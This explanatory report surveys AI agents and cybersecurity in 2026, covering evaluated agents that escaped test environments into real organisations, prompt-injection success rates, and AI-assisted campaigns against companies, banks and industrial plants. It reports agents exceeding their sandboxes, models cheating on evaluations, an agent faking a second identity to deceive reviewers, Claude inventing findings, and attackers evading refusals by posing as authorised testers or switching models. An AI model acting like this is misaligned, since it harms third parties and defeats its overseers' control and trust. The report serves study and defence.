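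OpenAI's own chronology supports the critics who blame human error. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents had a purpose beyond scoring well. But the technical report found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. That was a human mistake too, and better isolation would not undo it because a model could carry the behavior into other work.

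Other developers then searched their own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error by an outside testing firm had left it connected. Claude was arguably doing the task as described. One of the three organisations became a target because its name matched the fictional one in the exercise. Meta's Muse Spark broke into another company after a similar error by the same firm. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, but ended each intrusion once it had identified the company as real. The software developer Willison (2026) keeps a running list of such cases in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*.

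The UK's AI Security Institute had given its agents internet access on purpose. In 19 of 122 attempts at two challenges, they took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some against real people, though the attacks failed. The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* describes how Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website and sent the police a false tip about a murder. In both cases, the agents used forms that anyone could fill in, without breaking into a system.

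### How often hidden instructions work

Researchers measure indirect prompt injection by planting hostile text where an agent will read it, then counting how often the agent does what the attacker wants. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The firm collected 85 real runs of coding and personal agents and chose a point in each where an outsider could plausibly have inserted text. It then replayed each run from that point with hostile text written by its attacking AI, Shade. Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, so its attacks may work best on those models, and the report warns against using the results to compare models from different developers.

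The largest test below was a public contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Saban (2026) tested handwritten attacks on browser agents in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*. The other figures come from Anthropic's own publications, some as reported by VentureBeat and The Decoder.

| Agent | Design of the test | Attacks that succeeded |
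|---|---|---|
| 13 models using tools, writing code or operating a computer | Contest with 464 people and over 271,000 attempts; attackers saw the whole conversation, and the agent had to conceal the harmful act | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a browser | Handwritten attacks on web tasks with several steps | 0 of 140 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser | An attacker that adapts, with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% for the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |
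| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen | Up to 200 attempts | Without safeguards, 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th; with them, 57.1% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 5 in a browser, July 2026 | 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, general test by Gray Swan, July 2026 | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0%, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8 |

Repeated attempts help the attacker, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, eight attempts would give a 79 per cent chance of at least one success. Reaching that rate actually took about 200 attempts, so some situations must be far harder to attack than others, and an attacker who can choose the situation will look for the easy ones.

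Saban's finding of zero successful attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6 per cent, and it applies only to browsers. In a related test, handwritten attacks on the same models working as coding agents succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time. The hostile text was in a "skill", a set of instructions that the agent loads to learn a task. Saban concludes that developers have hardened their models mainly where researchers attack them most. Saban also attributes the high success rates in earlier papers, from 42 to 98 per cent, largely to attack text that a machine had optimised by trial and error. A capable state could produce such text, so tests with handwritten attacks are a weak guide to what it could do.

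*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that most browser agents refuse a plainly malicious request from the user, but that several models were much more likely to follow hidden instructions from a third party. Attacks that aimed to extract data were among the most successful.

These results show progress in browsers, but most of the detailed figures concern a single developer. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic had published prompt injection results for four types of agent use. OpenAI had published them only for connectors to other services, and had tested only known attacks. Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models. Low success rates for attacks also protect a single user better than a country, because an attacker who can easily write to thousands of offices needs only a few successes. OpenAI conceded in December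 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Foreign agents inside the state

The national-security argument about agents has three premises: agents are gaining wide access inside governments and utilities, their makers are foreign to most states, and those makers can change an agent's behaviour remotely. If all three are true, a foreign company, or a government with power over it, could spy on a state or disrupt it through software the state itself had installed.

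Evidence for wide access is mixed. In September 2025 an Anthropic executive said that hundreds of thousands of US government workers were already using Claude, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic makes its pitch to DC*. The company was offering the model to agencies for $1 a year, and its rivals had similar deals. But a worker who asks a chatbot to summarise a document has not given it the power to act. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that official adoption was cautious and tightly controlled at the Australian infrastructure operators they studied. They warn, however, that AI can also enter through features that appear in software an organisation already uses and that nobody has assessed. They also heard that some administrators with elevated permissions were using unapproved tools. An agent with an administrator's login could do far more damage than Northmoor's agent could.

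The premise about foreign makers is the strongest. Woodward and Rogoyski count only two producer states, the United States and China, which control about ninety per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. A foreign-made AI agent can also enter a government's systems without the government having installed it. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model under evaluation gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company learnt of this in August and told the government on 10 September by e-mailing a publicly listed address. OpenAI said that the model had accessed no personal health records, and apologised to a parliamentary inquiry.

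A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace the model, change its standing instructions or refuse certain uses without touching the customer's computers. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*, described how Anthropic's ban on surveillance restricted what the FBI and the Secret Service could do with Claude. An agency that buys Microsoft Office, by contrast, doesn't need permission for each use of Excel. In June 2026 Anthropic also withdrew two models worldwide after a US export directive. Customers knew what had happened in both cases. Neither case is evidence of a secret change that made an agent copy documents to its developer, which would be much more serious.

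States have long depended on foreign software that its makers update remotely, and agents add to that dependence in two ways. First, a single agent may hold logins to many systems that used to be separate. Second, inspecting an agent's code reveals little about what it will do, because its behaviour comes from training. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids remote changes, but it still has to trust how the model was trained.

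Governments have also acted on grounds other than an agent's nationality. The June directive limited which foreigners could use American models but did not address Americans' use of foreign models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* notes that the US government has also designated Anthropic, a domestic company, a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use. Australia set up a task force after the Medicare breach and is considering further regulation. A ban on foreign agents in Australian offices would not have prevented that breach, because the agent came from outside. Buying only domestic agents would not have protected Northmoor either, since a domestic agent can obey a hidden instruction just as easily.

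### What the limits cost

Limits on what an agent can do are effective regardless of who built the agent, and they don't depend on the model detecting an attack. The simplest is least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task requires. If Northmoor's agent could read supplier records but not edit bank details, the hidden instruction would fail even if the model tried to follow it. But the clerk would have to make genuine changes by hand, and someone would have to decide in advance what access each task needs. Deciding this in advance is awkward for agents, whose appeal is that they can handle tasks nobody has fully specified.

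An outage at Amazon shows what can happen when an agent's access is too broad. According to AI Digests (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, the company's coding agent Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. This took a cost-tracking service offline for 13 hours in one region of mainland China. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions and said any tool could have caused the failure, but some of its engineers disagreed. Narrower permissions would have helped whichever explanation is right. Binance rebuilt its internal AI tools and their access controls after the theft.

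With a separate identity, the agent has its own account instead of using the clerk's. Northmoor could then see that the agent had changed the bank details, and could shut it out without locking out the clerk. In FedScoop's *Agencies face big risks in 2026 with AI browsers*, Elad Schulman, who runs a company that sells AI security, urges US agencies to verify agents' identities because AI browsers blur the line between what a person and an agent intended. The burden is mostly administrative, since each agent adds an account to set up, review and protect from theft. A separate account doesn't protect against prompt injection if it has the same permissions as the clerk's.

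Human approval would have stopped the fraud at Northmoor if the clerk had rung the supplier before confirming the new account. But an agent that asks for approval at every step saves its user little time, and people who see dozens of requests a day tend to stop reading them. It therefore makes sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

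Agents can also deceive the people whose approval they need. Willison describes the most serious case at the AI Security Institute, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It opened a second account, posing as another person, to vouch for the code. Someone spotted the malware and warned the others publicly. Human review worked there, but the reviewer had to examine the code and ignore the agent's assurances.

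Isolation keeps an agent away from systems and networks that it doesn't need. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* reports that, after an agent submitted 20 US visa applications, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A developer can accept less realistic tests for a while, but an office agent without e-mail is of little use to an accounts clerk.

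Partial isolation leaves gaps. OpenAI's agents got out through one of the few connections their environment allowed, and they exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages even though each ran in its own sandbox. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, points out that office agents could use e-mail and shared documents in the same way, so one hijacked agent might pass hostile instructions to the next. Northmoor could reduce this risk by splitting the work between two agents. One would read the mail and pass on only dates and amounts, and the other would update the records without ever seeing the mail. The company would then lose the agents' help with any other information in the mail, such as a supplier's explanation of a late delivery.

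Logging allows people to stop an attack sooner and work out what happened, though it doesn't prevent one. Forrester, a consultancy, wants records of an agent's goal, tools, credentials, intermediate decisions and effects on other systems. These logs take up storage and reduce staff privacy, since they will contain whatever the agent read. Examining them is a larger burden. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that the company needed a search of that size to identify four incidents, one of which had happened in January and stayed undiscovered until August. OpenAI now says its monitoring lets staff halt training at once if a model goes online in ways it shouldn't. An infrastructure operator whose staff use unapproved AI tools may have no logs to search.

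## AI-run cyber attacks: what tests and real campaigns show

The agents that broke into Hugging Face got from a test environment into another company's systems without a person directing each step. How much such agents would help a criminal gang or an intelligence service depends on uplift and autonomy. Uplift is the difference between what an attacker can do with an AI model and without one, and it largely determines who can attack. It may be a new skill, or an existing one used faster or at lower cost. Autonomy is how much of the attack runs without people, which largely determines how many targets one team can handle at once.

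AI can help a great deal even when people lead the work. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, released fixes for flaws that security professionals had found with heavy help from AI. According to the magazine Mother Jones, experts had noted this type of flaw decades earlier but largely forgot it because it seemed too difficult to exploit. In August, researchers using new models from Google and OpenAI found a way to exploit it.

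Criminals also use models as assistants. *Elastic finds AI-assisted banking fraud ring in Mexico* (Tarre, 2026) describes a group that apparently used a language model to help build much of its malware. The programs watched victims' computers for banking activity and steered the victims into phone scams. Elastic, which investigated the group, presents the case as everyday use of AI, without autonomous agents. It is hard to judge how much the model helped because nobody knows how well the group would have written the programs without it.

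An attack can also be highly autonomous with almost no uplift. A simple program can try a list of stolen passwords on thousands of accounts overnight, so an AI agent that does the same job gives its owner no new ability. Scott Roberts, security chief of the software company UiPath, says in SBS's Korean-language report *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹* that automated attacks have been growing for more than 20 years, but AI models have now made them much easier.

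### The stages of an intrusion

Suppose an attacker wants the customer records of Northmoor, the fictional water company. The attacker starts with reconnaissance, studying the company from outside to learn which of its servers respond and what software they run. The attacker then gains initial access through a flaw, a stolen password or an employee who opens a malicious file. This often gives the attacker only one ordinary account on one computer.

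From there the attacker searches for stored passwords and keys, uses them to gain more privileges, and moves from machine to machine, which is called lateral movement. The attacker may also install a backdoor, a hidden way to return later. Finally, the attacker reaches the records and copies them out, though someone with other aims might encrypt or destroy them.

Small error rates compound over a long chain of steps. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of completing each of 32 steps, and no ability to retry, would finish the whole chain only 19 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it would finish 72 per cent of the time. Real agents can retry, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show how a modest gain in reliability can allow a model that usually gets stuck to finish most of the time.

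### A simulated company with 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones to test whether models can sustain a long attack. The network has about 20 computers in four separate parts, and the attacker starts with access to it. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

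In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack by any model. AISI later published results for newer models in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and, with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

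| Published | Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Strongest US models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but three of its ten attempts reached step 32, so the other seven must have stopped at about step 18 on average. With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three complete attacks to six could be due to chance. But of the two versions, only the newer one completed AISI's other simulation, which involves industrial equipment.

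The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* names GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 as the models that, on average, came close to completing the network. By July, four publicly released closed models and the open-weight model Kimi K3 had completed it at least once. The testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have met more refusals. The AISI blog had published no newer scores for this network by late October, although stronger models had come out.

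An AI-run attack costs little to attempt. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 estimate of about £65 per attempt from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The estimate was for the best public model at the time, which got through more than half of a simulated attack on a company but never finished. It completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model 18 months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a similar figure of roughly $85 for a full run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If a model that finished three attempts in ten cost £65 per attempt, each complete attack would cost a little over £200 on average. Stronger models may cost more per attempt, but even several times that sum would be trivial for a government.

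The simulation lacks much of what makes a real company hard to attack, including security software, defenders who respond to the intruder, and any penalty for a model that sets off an alarm. Its builders also made sure that a path to full control existed. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once someone has given it access. In July, AISI also found cheating by models in all its cyber evaluations, so testers have to read the records of a run before trusting its score.

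The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models, half American and half Chinese, on a network with defences, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. The models had to get from first access to control of every account, each with an attacking computer but no ready-made tools. Only Claude Mythos succeeded. According to the headline, a cheap piece of software then erased the firm's ranking of the models, so the other models' failures were partly due to a lack of supporting software, which an attacker would supply. The result weakens the objection that models succeed only on undefended networks, although a test network's defences may be much weaker than a bank's.

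AISI also uses shorter exercises that each test one skill. No model had solved an expert-level exercise before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of them. The institute uses such exercises to estimate the longest task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. By how much is unclear, because Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and some of the human times are estimates.

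### The campaign against thirty organisations

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic doesn't present its evidence for the attribution, and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, lists the group's connection to China only as likely.

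The group's operators entered a target into a framework built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The framework divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators posed as staff of security firms and told Claude it was helping to test a client's defences.

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours mapping a target's systems, finding a flaw and writing an exploit. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the plan and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours inside a database, copying account details, creating a backdoor and sorting the stolen material by its value to an intelligence service. A person needed five to 20 minutes to approve what to take.

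Anthropic estimates from the speed, number and pattern of requests that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. That figure measures effort, and the operation was far less autonomous in its decisions, because people still chose the targets and decided when to attack, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to remove.

Claude mainly increased the scale at which the group could operate. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and its own programming went into connecting them to Claude. Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups could now potentially mount similar attacks, but this case is weak support for that, because the company describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated. Expertise was also useful for checking the results, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords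 that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery.

### Four hundred banks as targets

A year later, criminals used a similar arrangement against financial institutions in Latin America. The security startup Straiker attributes the attacks to CyberCartel, a group active since at least 2012. Its report of 21 October 2026 describes a system in which Grok gathered information about targets, four agents based on Claude worked out how to attack them, and another Claude model coordinated the operation.

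The attackers told the models that the work was academic research, an authorised test or an internal audit. If Claude refused a task, the system passed it to Kimi, a Chinese model. If Kimi also refused, the system ran attack code that the group had prepared in advance, according to DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı*, a Turkish report on the findings. A refusal by one company's model therefore did not end an attack, and the automation did not always rely on AI.

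Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* reports that the CyberCartel hacking gang had 400 targets, and that nobody has independently verified the findings across all of them. This evidence does not support the headline claim of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* that the group stole data from more than 400 institutions.

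Straiker found a database copy with 4,493 records, including 2,911 e-mail addresses and 903 account numbers. It also listed six backdoors and more than 200 flaws in the targets' systems. The technology publication The Information examined stolen records from one institution and confirmed that they were sensitive. Straiker has not named the banks, and there is no figure for how many break-ins succeeded or how much money was stolen. Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) cautions that the extent of the damage and the accusations against particular people still need corroboration.

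The AI companies' responses support the claim that the group used their models, but don't show how much the models achieved. Anthropic investigated and revoked a compromised credential that had given the attackers access to Claude, and xAI began examining the use of Grok. Ken Huang, an adjunct professor at the University of San Francisco who reviewed the research, sees the case as proof that AI has lowered the barrier to sophisticated hacking. But CyberCartel had more than a decade of experience, so the case is better evidence that AI can help an established gang work faster than that it can create a new one.

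### A zero-day found with AI

In May 2026, Google reported that hackers had used AI both to discover and to exploit a zero-day. According to an Atlantic Council commentary, this was the first such case. The flaw would have let the hackers get around two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

The commentary argues that AI will make zero-days cheaper for companies that sell spyware and may also let governments build such tools themselves. Some of these companies keep several zero-days in reserve and switch to another when a patch closes the first. One flaw is not enough to establish either trend. The commentary also doesn't explain how much of the work the AI did, so the case is evidence that AI can help people do this work, but it provides little evidence about how much AI can do on its own.

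### From test scores to real harm

The campaigns on record appear less successful than the tests, in which a model can take over a simulated company in seven attempts out of ten and attempts are cheap. GTG-1002 got into a handful of about 30 organisations, and CyberCartel's success rate is unknown. But GTG-1002 was active seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Tom's Hardware reports that CyberCartel does not appear to have used Mythos either. Their results are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the strongest models of late 2026.

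The record is also selective. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude, but suggests that attackers probably use other frontier models in much the same way. Companies that sell security have a commercial reason to publicise alarming cases. Woodward and Rogoyski see a similar motive among AI developers, whose announcements about dangerous models help them attract attention in a costly race for investment. Victims often prefer not to disclose attacks, and attacks that nobody detects cannot be reported. The known campaigns are therefore evidence that a method works somewhere, but not of how common it is.

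Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether an attacker used AI. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated two other campaigns in Latin America and concluded that both relied on AI. One clue was a series of file names that looked like successive versions from a model. But a careful human programmer might name files the same way, and an attacker could rename them.

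Most known campaigns exploited familiar weaknesses. Woodward and Rogoyski list unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet, and argue that AI does not yet get attackers into systems where basic security is sound. Their argument fits GTG-1002, but Google's zero-day is a counterexample, and Straiker says that some of the flaws in CyberCartel's database were previously undocumented. Basic security still removes the easiest routes into an organisation, which matters most against attackers who can try hundreds of targets and need to breach only the weakest. A state that wants access to one ministry has more reason to pay for a new flaw. The NCSC considers it highly likely that AI-enabled intrusion tools will spread to more states and other groups.

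In its March tests, the NCSC found that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, which may give defenders an advantage. GTG-1002 was also noisy, with thousands of requests at a peak rate of several per second. But AISI's simulation does not penalise noise, so it gives models little reason to be quiet, and their scores do not show whether they could succeed quietly if an attacker told them to.

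An attacker's noisy activity helps defenders only if someone is monitoring for it. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002's sustained activity, banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations. The company does not say whether any of them had already detected the intruder. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer would have been monitoring its use.

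## Why a flaw in shared software can become a national emergency

A country can usually cope with attacks that hit one organisation at a time. Governments worry more about many essential services failing together. The argument for that worry has three premises: critical services run on a small number of shared software products, a flaw in one of those products is a flaw at every organisation that uses it, and AI makes such flaws easier to find and use. It concludes that an attacker could stop many services at once. The conclusion is harder to defend than the premises, because an attacker who controls a company's computers has not necessarily stopped its service.

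### Ten failures a year, or a thousand at once

Suppose a country has a thousand utilities. If each runs different software and has an independent 1 per cent chance each year that an attack will stop its service, about ten will fail in a typical year. If they all use the same component, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone exploits a flaw in it and stops them all, the average is still ten failures a year, but in most years none fail, and about once a century all thousand fail together.

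| | Separate software | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 10 | 10 |
| Ordinary year | 4 to 16 failures, in about 96 years out of 100 | No failures, in 99 years out of 100 |
| 30 or more failures | Less than once in a million years | Once in 100 years |
| All 1,000 at once | Practically never | Once in 100 years |

When ten utilities fail, their neighbours can lend repair crews, generators and tankers of water, but nobody can help if all thousand fail, so the harm grows faster than the number of failures. Each utility faces the same 1 per cent risk whether or not they all share a component. Its managers therefore have no reason of their own to avoid the shared component, and may prefer it because it is cheaper and better maintained. The extra risk falls on the country as a whole, which is one reason governments have to deal with it.

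The shared version is deliberately extreme, because a flaw may let an attacker into every utility without letting them cut off service at every one. If only one utility in twenty loses service after a break-in, the bad year brings about fifty failures instead of a thousand. But fifty is an average, and the defenses that limit the damage can also fail together. If most of the utilities use the same model of firewall, one flaw in it removes that defense at all of those utilities.

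### How much critical services share

Even specialised industrial equipment is widely shared. In August 2026 five US agencies warned of attacks on one family of programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small, rugged computers that read sensors and switch pumps, valves and motors. According to NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the attackers' main American targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. Defence companies use the same controllers.

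Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of the organisations in the programme, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The company doesn't show how it reached this figure, and "affect" could mean anything from a leaked address to a lost water supply. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how many people depend on a single supplier's code than of how badly an attack would hurt them.

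A flaw in one product is a flaw at all its users, as the second premise says, but an attacker can't necessarily reach it at all of them. The Siemens controllers most at risk are those that run outdated software and that anyone can reach from the internet. A utility whose controllers sit behind several well-maintained barriers has the same flaw but faces much less risk. Some owners don't know whether their controllers are exposed, because an outside contractor may have set up remote access without their realising it.

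In industrial systems, the shared weakness may be a design choice rather than a programming error. Many controllers carry out any correctly written command without checking who sent it. A supplier can't easily patch this, since the equipment is working as designed. AI that makes flaws easier to find therefore matters less here than it does for browsers and operating systems, and an attacker gains more from AI that can operate the equipment.

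Services can also fail together without sharing any software. For example, a power cut can stop the pumps at a waterworks. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) call the spread of a failure from one system to others a cascade, and warn that AI products could cause both cascades and failures through shared software. In their hypothetical example, a grid operator uses an AI assistant that consults manuals and incident reports. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching operation that looks routine. A hurried operator accepts it, which puts more strain on neighbouring systems. If many operators bought the same assistant, the corrupted source could mislead them all.

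Because AI-run attacks are cheap, one team can also attack many of these organisations at once. In a UK test covered by Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. Its safeguards were off, and no human defenders were responding. A thousand runs at that price would cost less than $200,000, though they would give the attacker control only of office networks.

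### From the office network to the pumps

If an intruder took over the mail and purchasing systems at Northmoor, the fictional water company, staff would lose their e-mail and suppliers might go unpaid, but water would keep flowing because other computers run the pumps. Operators traditionally separate the two sets of computers through segmentation, which means dividing a network into zones and limiting what can pass between them.

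The separation is rarely complete, because managers want production figures on their office computers and some device has to carry that data out of the plant. In October 2026 Booz Allen tested AI models on a laboratory copy of a factory network with real industrial equipment. One gateway in the plant's SCADA system, the software operators use to monitor and control the plant, already had open, logged-in connections to 14 devices. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that these included every PLC the model had found, so controlling the gateway gave the model a route to all of them.

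Past the gateway, the intruder faces specialised equipment that uses its own protocols, or formats for commands, which few criminals used to know. AI has probably weakened this obstacle the most, because manuals and programming libraries for common controllers are public and a model can turn them into working scripts.

An attacker who can send commands to industrial equipment may still not know which ones do damage. In one attack on an Israeli food producer, the intruder set the valves of a refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that most attackers lack this kind of process-specific engineering knowledge. ZionSiphon, a malicious program aimed at Israeli water plants, showed little of it. An error made the program delete itself before doing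 anything, and the function meant to raise chlorine levels only added text to a file.

A safety system, which shuts equipment down or prevents it from starting when conditions are dangerous, may still stop an intruder who knows the right command. In Booz Allen's laboratory, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and a remote command to start a motor failed because a setting allowed control only from the machine itself. Safety equipment can also become a target. One model found a protective relay, which cuts the power when it senses an electrical fault, repeatedly trying to contact a device that never responded. The model worked out how to impersonate that device, which might have given it control of the relay.

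Finally, Northmoor's staff could run some of the pumps and valves by hand. This is especially useful against simultaneous failure because it doesn't depend on the shared software. But staff have to know that something is wrong. The model that found the SCADA gateway also found that it could send commands to the controllers and "make the operator screens lie" at the same time. Northmoor would then need gauges outside the computer system and enough staff to read them.

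### Tests of AI on industrial systems

Four tests, including Booz Allen's, bear on how well AI gets past these obstacles. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes the earliest, a project with the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). AISI built Cooling Tower, a simulation that Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that the security company Frenos tested ten models on planning attacks.

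| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PNNL with Claude Sonnet 4, summer 2025 | Reproduce an attack on a model water treatment plant | Three hours, instead of weeks for people |
| AISI's Cooling Tower, spring 2026 | Complete the seven-step attack | First version of Mythos Preview failed; a newer one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Frenos, October 2026 | Write complete attack plans from supplied information | Three of ten models succeeded in about 90% of attempts |
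| Booz Allen, October 2026 | Reach eight goals on real equipment in a laboratory | All eight reached |

PNNL wanted to help defenders, who learn by replaying an attack, changing their defences and replaying it again. According to PNNL (2026), the attack had more than 100 steps. The researchers gave Claude ready-made tools for moving around computer networks, and when a tool for getting past a Windows security feature failed, Claude switched to another known method. The test shows that AI can save experts a lot of time. It is weaker evidence about what a novice could do, because experts built the system around the model.

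The Cooling Tower simulation included office IT as well as industrial equipment. In April, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT sections, so AISI cautioned that this failure did not show it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Within weeks, the newer version completed the whole simulation three times. But Cooling Tower was as undefended as AISI's simulated company, so these successes are little evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded plant.

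The Frenos results varied widely. Three models that the company considered frontier models produced working plans in 18 to 32 per cent of attempts, while the best open-weight model from outside the United States did so in 36 per cent and the best American open-weight model in 5 per cent. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can check what set the best three apart. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* adds that some plans assumed access that the attacker did not have or left out critical steps, which could make them fail completely at a real plant.

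Booz Allen provides the strongest evidence because the models it tested acted on real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The testers gave them the boundaries of the network and general directions, but no engineering documents. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model changed the wrong version of the operators' display, detected no effect, found the version in use and took over the screens. Firewalls and segmentation slowed the models or blocked some of their actions, but the models often found another way.

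InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that a person had to approve each use of a flaw and each physical action by the models. Most of the AI agents relied on the equipment's own commands and its weak checks on who was sending them. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but Booz Allen found that a single run combined work that used to take several specialists days. The test reveals least about whether AI can overcome a lack of process knowledge, the obstacle that has most often stopped human attackers, because moving a robotic arm takes less of that knowledge than wrecking a refrigeration plant.

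### Attacks on real plants

In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, as part of a campaign against several government organisations. The attacker had Claude survey the network. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how Claude found a server that linked the office to the plant's monitoring systems and identified it as important without being told. Claude then read the supplier's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the plant's operational technology.

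The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems, so Claude supplied the idea as well as the technical work. This matters to the argument about shared dependence because a criminal who breaks into hundreds of offices for their data could now discover which of them also control pumps. But Dragos saw no new OT-specific ability in the models, and stopping this attack did not require better password controls than many plants have. The campaign also predates Mythos Preview. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* quotes OpenAI as confirming that the attacker also used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise stolen material, and that OpenAI banned the accounts.

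The attackers behind the Siemens warning searched for controllers that were directly reachable from the internet, so they did not have to get through an office network first. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA found that they had used AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, to read and change data on the controllers. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. The agencies reported no physical damage, but the attackers had used AI against working industrial equipment in several sectors, which is closer to the feared scenario than the failed attempt in Monterrey.

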